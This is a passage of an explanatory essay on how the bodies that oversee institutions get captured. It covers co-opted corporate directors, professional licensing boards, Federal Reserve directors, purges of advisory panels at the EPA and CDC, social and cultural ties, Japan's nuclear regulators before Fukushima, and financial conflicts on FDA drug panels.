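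The study's strongest test of causation uses the 2002 stock exchange rules that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new directors, who necessarily arrived after the chief executive. Co-option therefore rose sharply for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's pay or performance. In this test, the effect on pay remained, the effect on dismissals remained with less statistical confidence, and the effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero.

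The test's estimate for pay is nearly four times the original one. Taken literally, it implies that moving from no co-option to full co-option would more than double a chief executive's pay, which is hard to believe. The method also assumes that the other reforms of 2002 affected companies that already complied as much as those that didn't, but they probably had the most effect on companies with few independent directors. The direction of the pay result seems more trustworthy than its size.

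Co-option has some predictive power, which points towards directors being loyal to the chief executive who appointed them. When a new chief executive arrives, co-option drops to zero because every sitting director joined earlier. If those directors were simply lenient people, they should go easy on the successor too, and co-option would predict little. But a chief executive may also choose directors who share his particular strategy, or who are acquaintances, and they would have no special sympathy for his successor either.

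The measure also doesn't show that the chief executive chose any of the directors. The 2002 rules also formally took nominations away from chief executives. In 1998 about 54 percent of companies either had the chief executive on the nominating committee or had no such committee, and by 2010 fewer than 2 percent did. Coles and colleagues believe that chief executives kept informal influence, which is plausible, but a director's arrival date can't confirm it. They also mention unpublished, preliminary results in which co-option was associated with higher company value at firms that depend heavily on specialized knowledge, perhaps because a secure chief executive can plan further ahead.

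### Licensing boards

Public bodies have no measure as clear as a share price, but their appointment rules often give the people being overseen a more obvious say in who oversees them. When the US Supreme Court decided *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* in 2015, the board that regulated the state's dentists had eight members. Six were practising dentists whom the state's other dentists had elected, and one was a hygienist whom the hygienists had elected. The governor appointed the eighth, a consumer.

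In the 1990s North Carolina's dentists began whitening teeth for substantial fees. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less in places such as shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries. The board sent at least 47 official letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and they largely did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused the board of an illegal conspiracy.

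The board replied that it was a state agency and that states are generally exempt from federal competition law. The court disagreed, by six votes to three. It held that when a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers are active participants in the market the board regulates, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, was concerned that people who earn their living in a market may confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing. He did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

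In dissent, Justice Alito asked whether a controlling number meant a majority, a smaller bloc that usually gets its way, or a chair who sets the agenda. He also asked whether a dentist who stopped practising during her term would still be a market participant. FTC staff answered part of this in guidance later that year. They said that a member who suspends her practice still counts as a market participant, and so does any licensed dentist, whether dentists elected her or the governor appointed her.

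So the law now classifies board members by their trade, not by who picked them. The elected dentists were openly insiders. But a state that wants to keep its board's immunity without paying for supervision could replace some of them with retired dentists who have given up their licences, or with public members whom the dental association suggests. Those members would probably not count towards the controlling number. The ruling was meant to limit the power of insiders, but it also gives states some reason to appoint members who are outsiders only in name.

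North Carolina's board was unusual mainly in holding elections. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, counted 1,790 American licensing boards for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) and found that state law required active members of the profession to make up a majority on 85 percent of them. In her 2025 book *The Licensing Racket*, which draws on years of attending board meetings, she argues that boards are too strict about letting newcomers in and too forgiving of licensed professionals who harm their clients. Concern for safety can't easily explain both faults, since a board that cared only about safety would be strict in both cases.

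Researchers have been testing statistically whether more public members improve licensing boards since at least 1989. Elizabeth Graddy and Michael Nichol published two papers on licensing board reform in 1989 and 1990. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared state medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff or were organizationally independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight did not appear to make a difference. This casts doubt on the idea that a few lay seats will fix a board, but it doesn't show that lay members are useless. Frequent discipline is only a rough sign of good discipline, and a lay member without staff may have little chance of finding a bad doctor.

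### Who elects the public's directors at the Federal Reserve

The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks in the United States carry out much of the central bank's work, including the day-to-day supervision of many commercial banks. Each has nine directors. The commercial banks that belong to the system elect three Class A directors to represent banks and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Board of Governors, the federal agency that oversees the Reserve Banks, appoints the three Class C directors, who also represent the public.

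A Class B director may not work for a bank or sit on its board. That is a sensible test of whether someone is an outsider, but only banks elect Class B directors. No other body covered so far lets the regulated institutions choose the public's representatives so openly.

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered its investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the arrangement. In *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), the GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors with links to institutions that had used the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. It found no evidence that the New York directors took part in decisions about those loans. It recommended that the Reserve Banks recruit directors from a wider range of backgrounds, spell out the directors' role in supervision, set up a clear process for waiving conflict-of-interest rules and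 publish their ethics policies.

The most embarrassing case involved a director the banks had not elected, Stephen Friedman, a former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He became chairman of the New York Fed's board in 2008 as a Class C director, while also sitting on Goldman's board and owning its shares. This was allowed until September 2008, when Goldman became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve and his position broke the rules for Class C directors. The New York Fed asked the Board of Governors for a waiver and received it in January 2009. In December and January, Friedman bought more than 50,000 additional Goldman shares. He resigned that May after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the purchases, and denied having done anything improper.

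His case shows that the appointment process is not always to blame. The appointing authority was independent of the banks, and he was eligible when it chose him. The tie became a problem because his company later became one of the regulated institutions, and then because his overseers took months to decide and let him stay.

Congress later barred Class A directors from voting for president of a Reserve Bank. Class B directors, whom the banks also elect, still hold three of the six votes. The harm is probably modest in practice, since the Board of Governors must approve the president and makes the supervisory rules.

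### A commission that can block rules

Politicians can also influence who is appointed to oversee the regulated side. Fernández-i-Marín, Jordana and Bianculli (2016), in *Are regulatory agencies independent in practice?*, studied members of Spanish regulatory boards from 1979 to 2010. Members with a background in public administration were more vulnerable to political changes than those with political ties, and appointment rules also affected members' vulnerability. Members who want to keep their seats may therefore have reason to seek a politician's support.

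Many American states give part-time citizen boards power over environmental policy. *The Role and Implications of Citizen Environmental Boards in State-Level Policy-Making* (Arbuckle, 2013) reports that supporters expect such boards to weigh several points of view and produce rules that people accept as legitimate. Critics think the boards divide authority and make it easier for interest groups to influence policy. Arbuckle assumes that the dominant political coalition designs a board to carry out its own preferences.

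State legislators set up North Carolina's Rules Review Commission to restrain agencies whose rules had drawn complaints from businesses, and they appoint its members. The commission can reject an agency's rule, subject to appeal in the courts. In the mid-2000s INDY Week, a newspaper in the state, searched public records on the ten members and concluded that most had ties to people or companies with a stake in the rules. Several worked in property development or represented developers. Two were registered lobbyists, paid to influence the legislators who had appointed them.

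This account comes from one newspaper, and the membership has long since changed. The paper conceded that it had rarely found a direct link between a member's vote and her own profit. Some of its evidence is weak. The members and their spouses had given about $42,000 to state candidates and parties since 1989, which is not much for ten households over about fifteen years. The lobbyists are a more serious concern, because both they and their clients needed the legislators' goodwill. The chairwoman also once argued that the governor's ethics order did not bind the commission, because only legislators had appointed it. She later began reading part of the order aloud at meetings, after critics complained about a vote on stormwater rules.

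### Governments that replace a panel over its conflicts

An accusation of bias can also help an appointing authority take control of a panel. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on its advisory committees. He said that scientists on three of the committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that people who depended on the agency for money could not advise it independently.

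Pruitt's argument has merit, because these committees check the science behind the EPA's decisions, and a grant from the EPA is a financial tie to the institution they oversee. Opponents replied that the EPA awards grants competitively and does not make them depend on the advice a scientist gives. They also said the ban would remove many of the people who knew most about pollution. The details of the policy weakened Pruitt's case. It exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received EPA grants, and scientists funded by companies that the EPA regulates faced no matching ban, only the ordinary ethics rules.

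In February 2020 a federal judge in New York struck down the ban, and in April a federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against it. Both courts found that the EPA had failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier position that ordinary ethics rules were enough to deal with grants. Neither decided whether grants make advisers biased. The EPA dropped the policy. In March 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator dismissed every member of the two most prominent committees, saying he wanted to restore their scientific integrity. The second Trump administration dismissed their successors in January 2025.

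The larger dispute concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and began appointing his own. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he was acting to restore public trust, according to AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows*, and he called the committee "plagued" with conflicts of interest. He also complained that some members were last-minute Biden appointees, and his department added that without the removals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. The department's argument is about who chooses the members, and it would apply equally to a panel with no conflicts.

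Kennedy had said that 97 percent of the committee's members had conflicts. A research letter in the medical journal JAMA, *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, traces the figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. The researchers also counted the conflicts that members reported at meetings from 2000 to 2024. The Sun's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members* reports that ACIP's yearly rate of reported conflicts fell from 42.8 percent to 5 percent, and CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* gives an average of 13.5 percent over the period. Kennedy's complaint therefore had some basis in the committee's past, but much less by the time he fired its members.

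Most of the reported conflicts were research grants. Less than 1 percent involved personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or shares, the USC Schaeffer Center notes. The count included some links that the committee's own rules might not have treated as conflicts, but it relied on members' disclosures, so it would miss anything they hid. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* reports that only one of the 17 people Kennedy removed had disclosed a potential conflict. She was a paediatrician who had run vaccine trials, and she had already dealt with the conflict by recusing herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research.

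Some of Kennedy's supporters object to the old members' outlook, which the figures on money don't measure. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has represented Kennedy, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines and very little about vaccine safety, and that the new ones brought some balance. A committee of vaccine experts may well share assumptions that outsiders would question, but showing this would require evidence about the committee's decisions, such as a safety signal that it ignored.

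The removals also changed the committee's relationship with Kennedy. If we apply Coles and colleagues' measure with the secretary in place of the chief executive, co-option rose from zero to one within days. Kennedy had appointed every member, and they had all just seen him remove their predecessors. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs panels like this, requires safeguards so that a committee's advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest".

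The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had ignored the act's requirement of a balanced committee and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes by the new committee, including one to downgrade the recommendation of hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. Retsef Levi, one of the blocked members, asked how a judge could be qualified to assess their qualifications, in an interview quoted in tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The newsletter belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead and that is trying to join the case. Siri instead blames the government's lawyers for never giving the court the members' CVs.

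The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had paralysed the committee because any new appointees might face the same challenge. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health. Chief Judge David Barron was sceptical of Murphy's order on narrower grounds, saying it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. A court can have good reason to think a minister has packed a panel but lack a clear power to remove the people he chose.

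The CDC invited nominations for new members on 30 October. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a post sympathetic to Kennedy's aims, reports that by mid-November the committee had cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next for 24–26 February 2027. In August the Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that private insurers don't have to cover the vaccine until the committee recommends it, and that some people have already paid for it themselves.

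## Friendship and shared outlook

A member of an oversight body may judge the institutions it oversees too gently because she likes their people or thinks the way they do, even if she doesn't owe them her seat or take their money. Suppose the ethics board member whose old friend wants to run a risky surgical trial is also a surgeon. She trusts his account of how the first patients died, so she asks him fewer questions than she would ask a stranger. If she finds a flaw, she may mention it to him in private rather than embarrass him in front of the board. She also wants people in her field to keep inviting her to their conferences and dinners, and they might stop if she gets a reputation for blocking colleagues' trials.

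She may also think that a 4 percent death rate is normal for a new operation, because the surgeons she trained with all thought so. She would apply this belief just as readily to a surgeon she had never met, whereas her trust and tact toward her friend depend on knowing him. Friendship should therefore lead to leniency toward particular people or companies, while a shared outlook should lead to leniency toward the whole field.

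Rules can cover friendship, at least roughly. A disclosure form can include questions about whether a member belongs to the same club as an executive or used to work with him, and in *Oracle* a court examined such links in much more detail. But Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert in Delaware, doubted that regulators could say where a social tie begins. "Is it one lunch a week, is it two lunches?" he asked, in a report by Carrier Management, a trade publication for insurers.

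A shared outlook is even harder to regulate than friendship. Anyone who knows a subject has some idea of what counts as a reasonable risk, so a disclosure form that asked about it would flag every competent candidate. Recusal would not help, because the member would have to withdraw from every case. A power to remove members for their outlook would also be easy to abuse, as the fight over the vaccine committee suggests.

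### Directors with social ties to the chief executive

Much of the statistical evidence on social ties comes from company boards. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005. It counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if they shared at least two characteristics from a list that included university, home region, military service, academic discipline and industry. By the usual financial and family tests, 87 percent of boards were independent, but only 62 percent were also socially independent. Boards that were independent in both ways paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance, and were quicker to replace the chief executive when results were poor.

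Hwang and Kim's list measures similarity as much as friendship. Two economists from Texas may well see business the same way even if they have never met. The results therefore can't separate the effect of friendship from that of a shared outlook.

In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) used ties that more often mean two people know each other. Their sample covers 2,083 companies in the S&P 1500 from 2000 to 2007. A director had a tie to the chief executive if they currently served together at another company, had both worked for another company in the past, had graduated from the same school within a year of each other, or had both been active in the same club or charity. On the average board, 15 percent of directors had such a tie. At Citigroup in 2001, 56 percent of directors had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill.

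About 69 percent of the tied directors counted as independent under the formal rules. The number of formally independent directors on a board had no clear link to the company's value, but a modest positive link appeared when Fracassi and Tate stopped counting tied directors as independent. Tighter independence rules after 2002 raised the share of independent directors but did not change the share of tied ones.

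Powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they already knew. Fracassi and Tate measured power with an index of provisions that protect managers from shareholders. Where the index was one standard deviation higher, new directors had 18 percent more ties to the chief executive than average. The pattern also held for ties through clubs and charities alone, which reveal little about a person's professional ability. It is therefore probably not explained just by chief executives being better able to judge the ability of people they have worked with.

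Acquisitions are a good test of whether a board stands up to the chief executive, who often proposes them but needs the board's approval. Companies with more tied directors made acquisitions more often. Judging by share prices in the three days around the announcement, their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids did. (These figures leave out any gain to the shareholders of the companies they were buying.)

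The main objection to all such studies is that companies with tied directors may also differ from others in ways that affect the results. A domineering founder might fill the board with friends and overpay for acquisitions, but he might overpay just as much with a board of strangers. Researchers can't adjust for his temperament as they can for the company's size or industry. A company in trouble might also appoint directors its chief executive trusts, and they could then be wrongly blamed for problems they were brought in to solve. Hwang and Kim's results are the most open to this objection because they rest largely on comparing companies with different boards.

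Fracassi and Tate studied what happened after 101 independent directors died and 866 retired at or beyond their company's mandatory age. Of these 967 directors, 151 had ties to the chief executive. Deaths and scheduled retirements usually have little to do with company performance, and comparing tied directors with the rest accounts for the general effect of losing an experienced colleague. After a tied director left, the company's market value relative to its assets rose by about 7 percent more than after other departures. The gain appeared mainly where shareholders had weak rights, although the difference between those companies and the rest was not statistically clear.

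This design controls for the effect of a domineering founder, since he is there both before and after the director leaves. It only partly controls for a company being in trouble, because directors can delay retirement, and those close to the chief executive might stay until a crisis has passed. Deaths avoid this problem, but only 17 tied directors died, and the similar estimate from deaths alone could be due to chance. Even the main result was only marginally significant in most versions of the test, and 7 percent seems a large effect for one director on a board of about nine. The study is decent evidence that ties to the chief executive do harm, though its estimate of the size of that harm is weak.

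In *The Audit Committee: Management Watchdog or Personal Friend of the CEO?* (2014), Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels, accounting professors at Tilburg University, studied the audit committees of about 2,000 American companies to see whether the kind of tie between directors and the chief executive matters. Almost 40 percent of the committee members had social ties to the chief executive, according to Carrier Management. Where the ties were friendships of the kind people form in clubs and charities, companies manipulated their reported earnings more, and weak financial controls were less likely to come to light. Professional ties, which they call advice networks, did not have these effects.

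The contrast partly answers the objection about hidden differences. If companies with well-connected boards kept worse accounts for other reasons, professional ties should have looked harmful too. The contrast does not rule out the possibility that a chief executive who wants to manipulate earnings picks friends because they will let him. The result also conflicts with Fracassi and Tate's finding that ties from past jobs and ties from clubs both did harm. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A former colleague may be strict about the accounts, where professional standards apply, but give way on an acquisition, which depends more on the chief executive's judgement.

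Ties among overseers seem to improve oversight. Zhao (2022), in *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness*, examined American companies from 2000 to 2017. Chief executives received less excess pay when members of the pay committee had more ties to one another, and companies manipulated earnings less when members of the audit committee did. Both problems grew worse after a member with such ties died. Zhao attributes this to people sharing information and voicing doubts more readily with those they know. If so, a general rule against friendship would be a mistake, because the harm comes from friendship with the person a member is supposed to check.

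### Cultural capture

Financial regulators in the United States gave banks much of what they wanted in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In 1995, for example, Citibank was fighting a customer's lawsuit over late fees when its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Some officials may have hoped for a job at a bank, but many seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper for everyone. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked how they came to believe this.

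Kwak describes three routes to what he calls "cultural capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants by shaping how regulators see the world.

*Identity* matters because people trust members of their own group. Officers in training with the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. One of the institution's executives mistook an employee of its usual regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," the employee replied. The regulator probably kept staff on the premises, as most regulators of big banks do.

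Status can make an argument more persuasive than it deserves to be. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but other players still made the "stars" better offers of money. An official who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to decide whether to believe bankers who had wealth and glamour, and whose theories Nobel laureates supported.

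Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. Gary Gensler, then head of the federal derivatives regulator, estimated in 2011 that more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. Even one meeting can have an effect. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who concluded "I have been corrupted, a little" after a Treasury briefing left him more sympathetic to the officials, although Kwak notes that the only material benefit on offer was cookies.

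The experiments show these influences mostly among students and other volunteers playing for small sums. They don't show how strongly the influences act on a regulator who has months to study a rule and a legal duty to explain it. Kwak himself writes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In a 2013 post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he said that the hard part had been distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". Presidents who favoured deregulation had appointed officials who already agreed with them, long before bankers began socialising with those officials.

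One of Kwak's examples fits poorly with the idea that people win arguments because of their status. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. Few critics could have had more status with that audience, but senior figures attacked his argument and policy did not change. By then belief in free markets may have been part of how central bankers saw themselves, or they may have thought he was wrong.

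Kwak's account is more useful for identifying where the danger is greatest. He expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators and industry representatives have similar backgrounds and many social connections, where the industry has prestige and a purpose regulators admire, and where the issues are technically complex.

### Japan's nuclear regulators before 2011

Nuclear power in Japan met most of these conditions. It was technically difficult, relatively few people understood it, and the government had promoted it for decades as the answer to the country's lack of fuel. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and knocked out its backup power. Three reactors melted down.

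Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident, and the commission held 900 hours of hearings. Its 2012 report described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as regulatory capture. The agency belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. A separate panel of outside experts, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to provide a second check.

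Some of the evidence points to a shared outlook. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* says that regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. The regulators also showed little interest in safety measures from abroad. Officials who think this way can neglect a danger without anyone asking them to, since a strict new rule would imply that the old plants had never been safe enough.

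But the investigators found that both the regulators and TEPCO knew a tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. Scientific American quotes a similar finding that both knew the plant needed structural reinforcement under new guidelines. The regulators left it to TEPCO to act.

In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure. It told the operators that they need not, because such a failure was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. A panel that had honestly reached this view would have had its own reasons. Its members may have trusted the operators so completely that the request seemed natural, or they may have known that the reasoning was weak and wanted someone else to supply it. Either way, the outside experts were not providing an independent check.

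TEPCO also applied a good deal of deliberate pressure. It feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it resisted them through the power companies' federation. Fukushima therefore fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture better than American banking does, and is a less clear example of cultural capture. The agency was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its officials had a reason to go easy on the industry whatever they believed. The investigators also spoke to regulators after the disaster, when a sincere but mistaken belief in safety was less damaging to admit than collusion.

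In his introduction to the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the failures to characteristics of Japanese culture, such as a reluctance to question authority. That explanation is too broad, because it would apply equally to the managers of the Onagawa nuclear plant, who were also Japanese. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake but shut down safely, partly because its operator had built it on higher ground.

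### Telling shared outlook from honest agreement

A member who usually sides with the industry may do so because the industry is usually right. A disaster does not prove that the member was wrong to side with it, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Kwak compares such a decision to a football team's good gamble that loses the ball.

The direction of a panel's mistakes is better evidence. Suppose a later review finds 20 wrong decisions, of which 16 favoured the industry. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour the industry only about 0.6 percent of the time. However, mistakes in the industry's favour are easier to find, because a dangerous drug that the panel approves will injure people, while a safe one that it rejects never reaches the market. The panel may also have had good reason to prefer one kind of mistake, for instance if patients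 had no other treatment.

Researchers could isolate the effects of friendship and status more cleanly by giving members the same proposal under different applicants' names and seeing whether their verdicts changed. This test would miss a shared outlook, because the members would be equally lenient with everyone. To detect it, the researchers would need a second panel with the relevant skills but different training, such as aviation engineers reviewing a nuclear plant. A difference between the panels' verdicts would show that they had different ideas of reasonable risk, but not whose idea was better. In a small field, such as the evaluation of AI systems, researchers may struggle to find enough qualified people for a second panel.

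It also helps to know when a member formed her view. If she held it before she met anyone from the industry, contact cannot have produced it, though the view may be why someone chose her. If she moved towards the industry's position after joining, she may have absorbed its assumptions or learnt something true. Her reasons can help to show which, because someone who has learnt something can usually say what it was and what evidence would change her mind again. A body could ask its members to write down their views, and what evidence would change them, before they hear from the regulated side, which is roughly the reverse of what the Nuclear Safety Commission did.

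## Money, past employers and future jobs

Payments, shares and jobs usually leave records, so researchers can trace them more easily than friendship or outlook. These financial and job ties can affect a decision in different ways. Suppose a cardiologist sits on a panel about to vote on a company's new heart drug.

If a drug company pays an outside member of the body reviewing its drug $20,000 a year for advice, she might lose next year's contract if she votes against the drug. She also meets the company's scientists regularly and may hear their account of the drug before anyone else's. If she owns shares in the company, she can estimate her gain from approval. For example, a $40,000 holding would gain $2,000 if the share price rose by 5 percent. Shares in a rival company would give her a reason to vote against the drug.

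If an outside member left a job at the company ten years ago and kept no shares or pension, her vote cannot make her richer. The job may still influence her through the friends she made and the assumptions she picked up there. It may also have taught her how companies make weak results look strong.

The influence of a job that an outside member hopes to get is harder to identify, because she may not know which company will offer it. She has a reason to please every company that might hire her, including those that have never paid her. A senior post in industry could also pay far more than a few days of consulting. But hoping for a job does not necessarily make her lenient, and some studies link moves to industry with tougher enforcement.

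### What a disclosure form can catch

About 30 advisory committees, made up mostly of outside experts, advise the FDA on drugs, vaccines, medical devices and tobacco. Before a meeting, members fill in Form 3410, a confidential report of any interests linked to the topic. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes what the form covers.

| Tie | What members must report | What the form can miss |
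|---|---|---|
| Current payments | Jobs, consulting, contracts and grants that are current or under negotiation | Payments that nobody discussed until after the vote |
| Shareholdings | Stocks, bonds, retirement plans and trusts, including those of a spouse or dependent child | Holdings that the member leaves out |
| Past employment | Relationships that could make the member look partial, with no set time limit | Old jobs that the member thinks irrelevant |
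| Hoped-for employment | A job under negotiation | A job the member wants but has not discussed with anyone |

The form works best for current payments and shares, because a member can copy the details from a contract or a brokerage statement. The form still depends on her honesty. FDA officials told the GAO that they rely on members' own disclosures and don't check other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant. A journalist may later find a payment that a member hid, but there is no record of a job she only hopes to get. An evaluator of AI systems who hoped to join a developer, but had not yet approached it, would also have nothing to report on a form like this.

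A company can also reward an adviser after the vote. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes drug companies paying FDA advisers after votes, which critics call a "pay-later conflict". It also cites a study of agency staff, rather than committee members, in which 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs later worked or consulted for industry. Any of these people could have truthfully completed a disclosure form at the time of the decision.

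### Votes on drug panels

FDA committees offer an unusually good test of whether money affects decisions, because members vote in public on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, and the meeting transcripts record their votes and at least some of their interests. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency's action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). Some of that agreement would occur even if the committees had no influence, since they look at the same evidence as the agency's staff.

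*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. The researchers worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At least one voter declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, and voters declared conflicts in 28 percent of their individual appearances at meetings. More than half of the regular committee members had a conflict at 22 percent of meetings. Recusals occurred in only about 1 percent of cases.

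The most common conflicts were consulting work and investments. Conflict rates ranged from 10 percent of appearances on the reproductive health committee to 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee. Seven of the 16 committees kept their rate at or below 20 percent, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that the FDA could find experts with fewer ties if it tried. That may be harder in some specialities than in others.

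To see whether conflicts affected votes, the researchers examined 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. At 43 of them, at least one voter had a conflict. Excluding the conflicted voters made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of these meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but did not reverse the majority at any of them.

The change in margins is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a panel votes 12–0 for a drug and we remove three members, the margin falls from twelve to nine even if money influenced nobody. Many of the votes were unanimously in favour, so this effect probably explains a good part of the shift.

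Lurie and colleagues also compared voters within the same meeting, which avoids this problem. Those with any conflict were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than those with none. The clearest effect came from ties to competitors of the sponsor, the company seeking approval. Voters with those ties were 20 percent more likely to back the sponsor's drug, which seems to be against their financial interest. The researchers suggest that financial ties may have been a sign of a generally friendly attitude to industry. The FDA may also have screened out the worst sponsor ties. Only eleven meetings could be used to study ties to the sponsor itself, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether those ties raised or lowered the chance of a yes vote.

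The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA welcomed the study as proof that the agency's conflict rules worked. It also reported that removing conflicted voters would have changed none of the results in 221 meetings, although the researchers had tested only 76. Even for those 76, recounting without the conflicted members' votes does not remove any influence their comments had on how their colleagues voted.

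### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with a financial interest only in the sponsor from those with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors.

Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no financial ties had. Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no. If a member without ties has a 60 percent chance of voting yes, her odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives about 2.2, which is a chance of about 69 percent. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no other affected company had 4.97 times the odds, which in the same example would mean an 88 percent chance of voting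 yes.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from members without ties. Their interests may cancel out, since approval helps one company that pays them and hurts another. An expert whom several companies want to hire also depends less on any one of them. A rule that counted ties would treat her as more compromised than a colleague with one client, although the voting data suggest she is less so.

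The advisory board result does not prove that serving on such a board changed anyone's vote. A company is likely to invite scientists who already believe in its drug, and they may accept because they believe in it. The cause matters less to someone choosing a panel than to a researcher, because a member who is very likely to side with the sponsor is a poor choice for an impartial seat even if she favored the drug before the company invited her.

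### Why both studies can be right

Pham-Kanter found that some ties shift votes, while Lurie's team found that removing conflicted voters would not have changed a result. Both can be true because a tie can make one member more likely to vote yes without changing the majority.

On a panel of 13 voters, about the typical size in the earlier study, a drug needs seven yes votes for a simple majority. If each member independently has an 80 percent chance of voting yes, the drug wins more than 99 percent of the time. That remains true if three members have ties that multiply their odds of voting yes by 1.49, so a researcher could study dozens of such meetings without seeing a result change. If each member instead starts with a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the same ties raise the drug's chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent.

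Most of the votes in the 2006 study were probably closer to the first case, and 34 of the 76 were unanimous. The later study's result is also consistent with the 2006 study, which did not find an effect of sponsor ties. A rise from 60 to 69 percent makes a yes vote about 15 percent more likely, which is well within the range of effects compatible with the 2006 study's eleven usable meetings.

Some votes are close. In 2005 an FDA panel considered whether three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, should stay on the market despite their risks. Lurie and colleagues report that 93 percent of the votes cast by members who had received consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56 percent of the votes cast by members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting fell outside the period that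 Lurie and colleagues studied, and their method would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general discussion rather than a review of a specific product.

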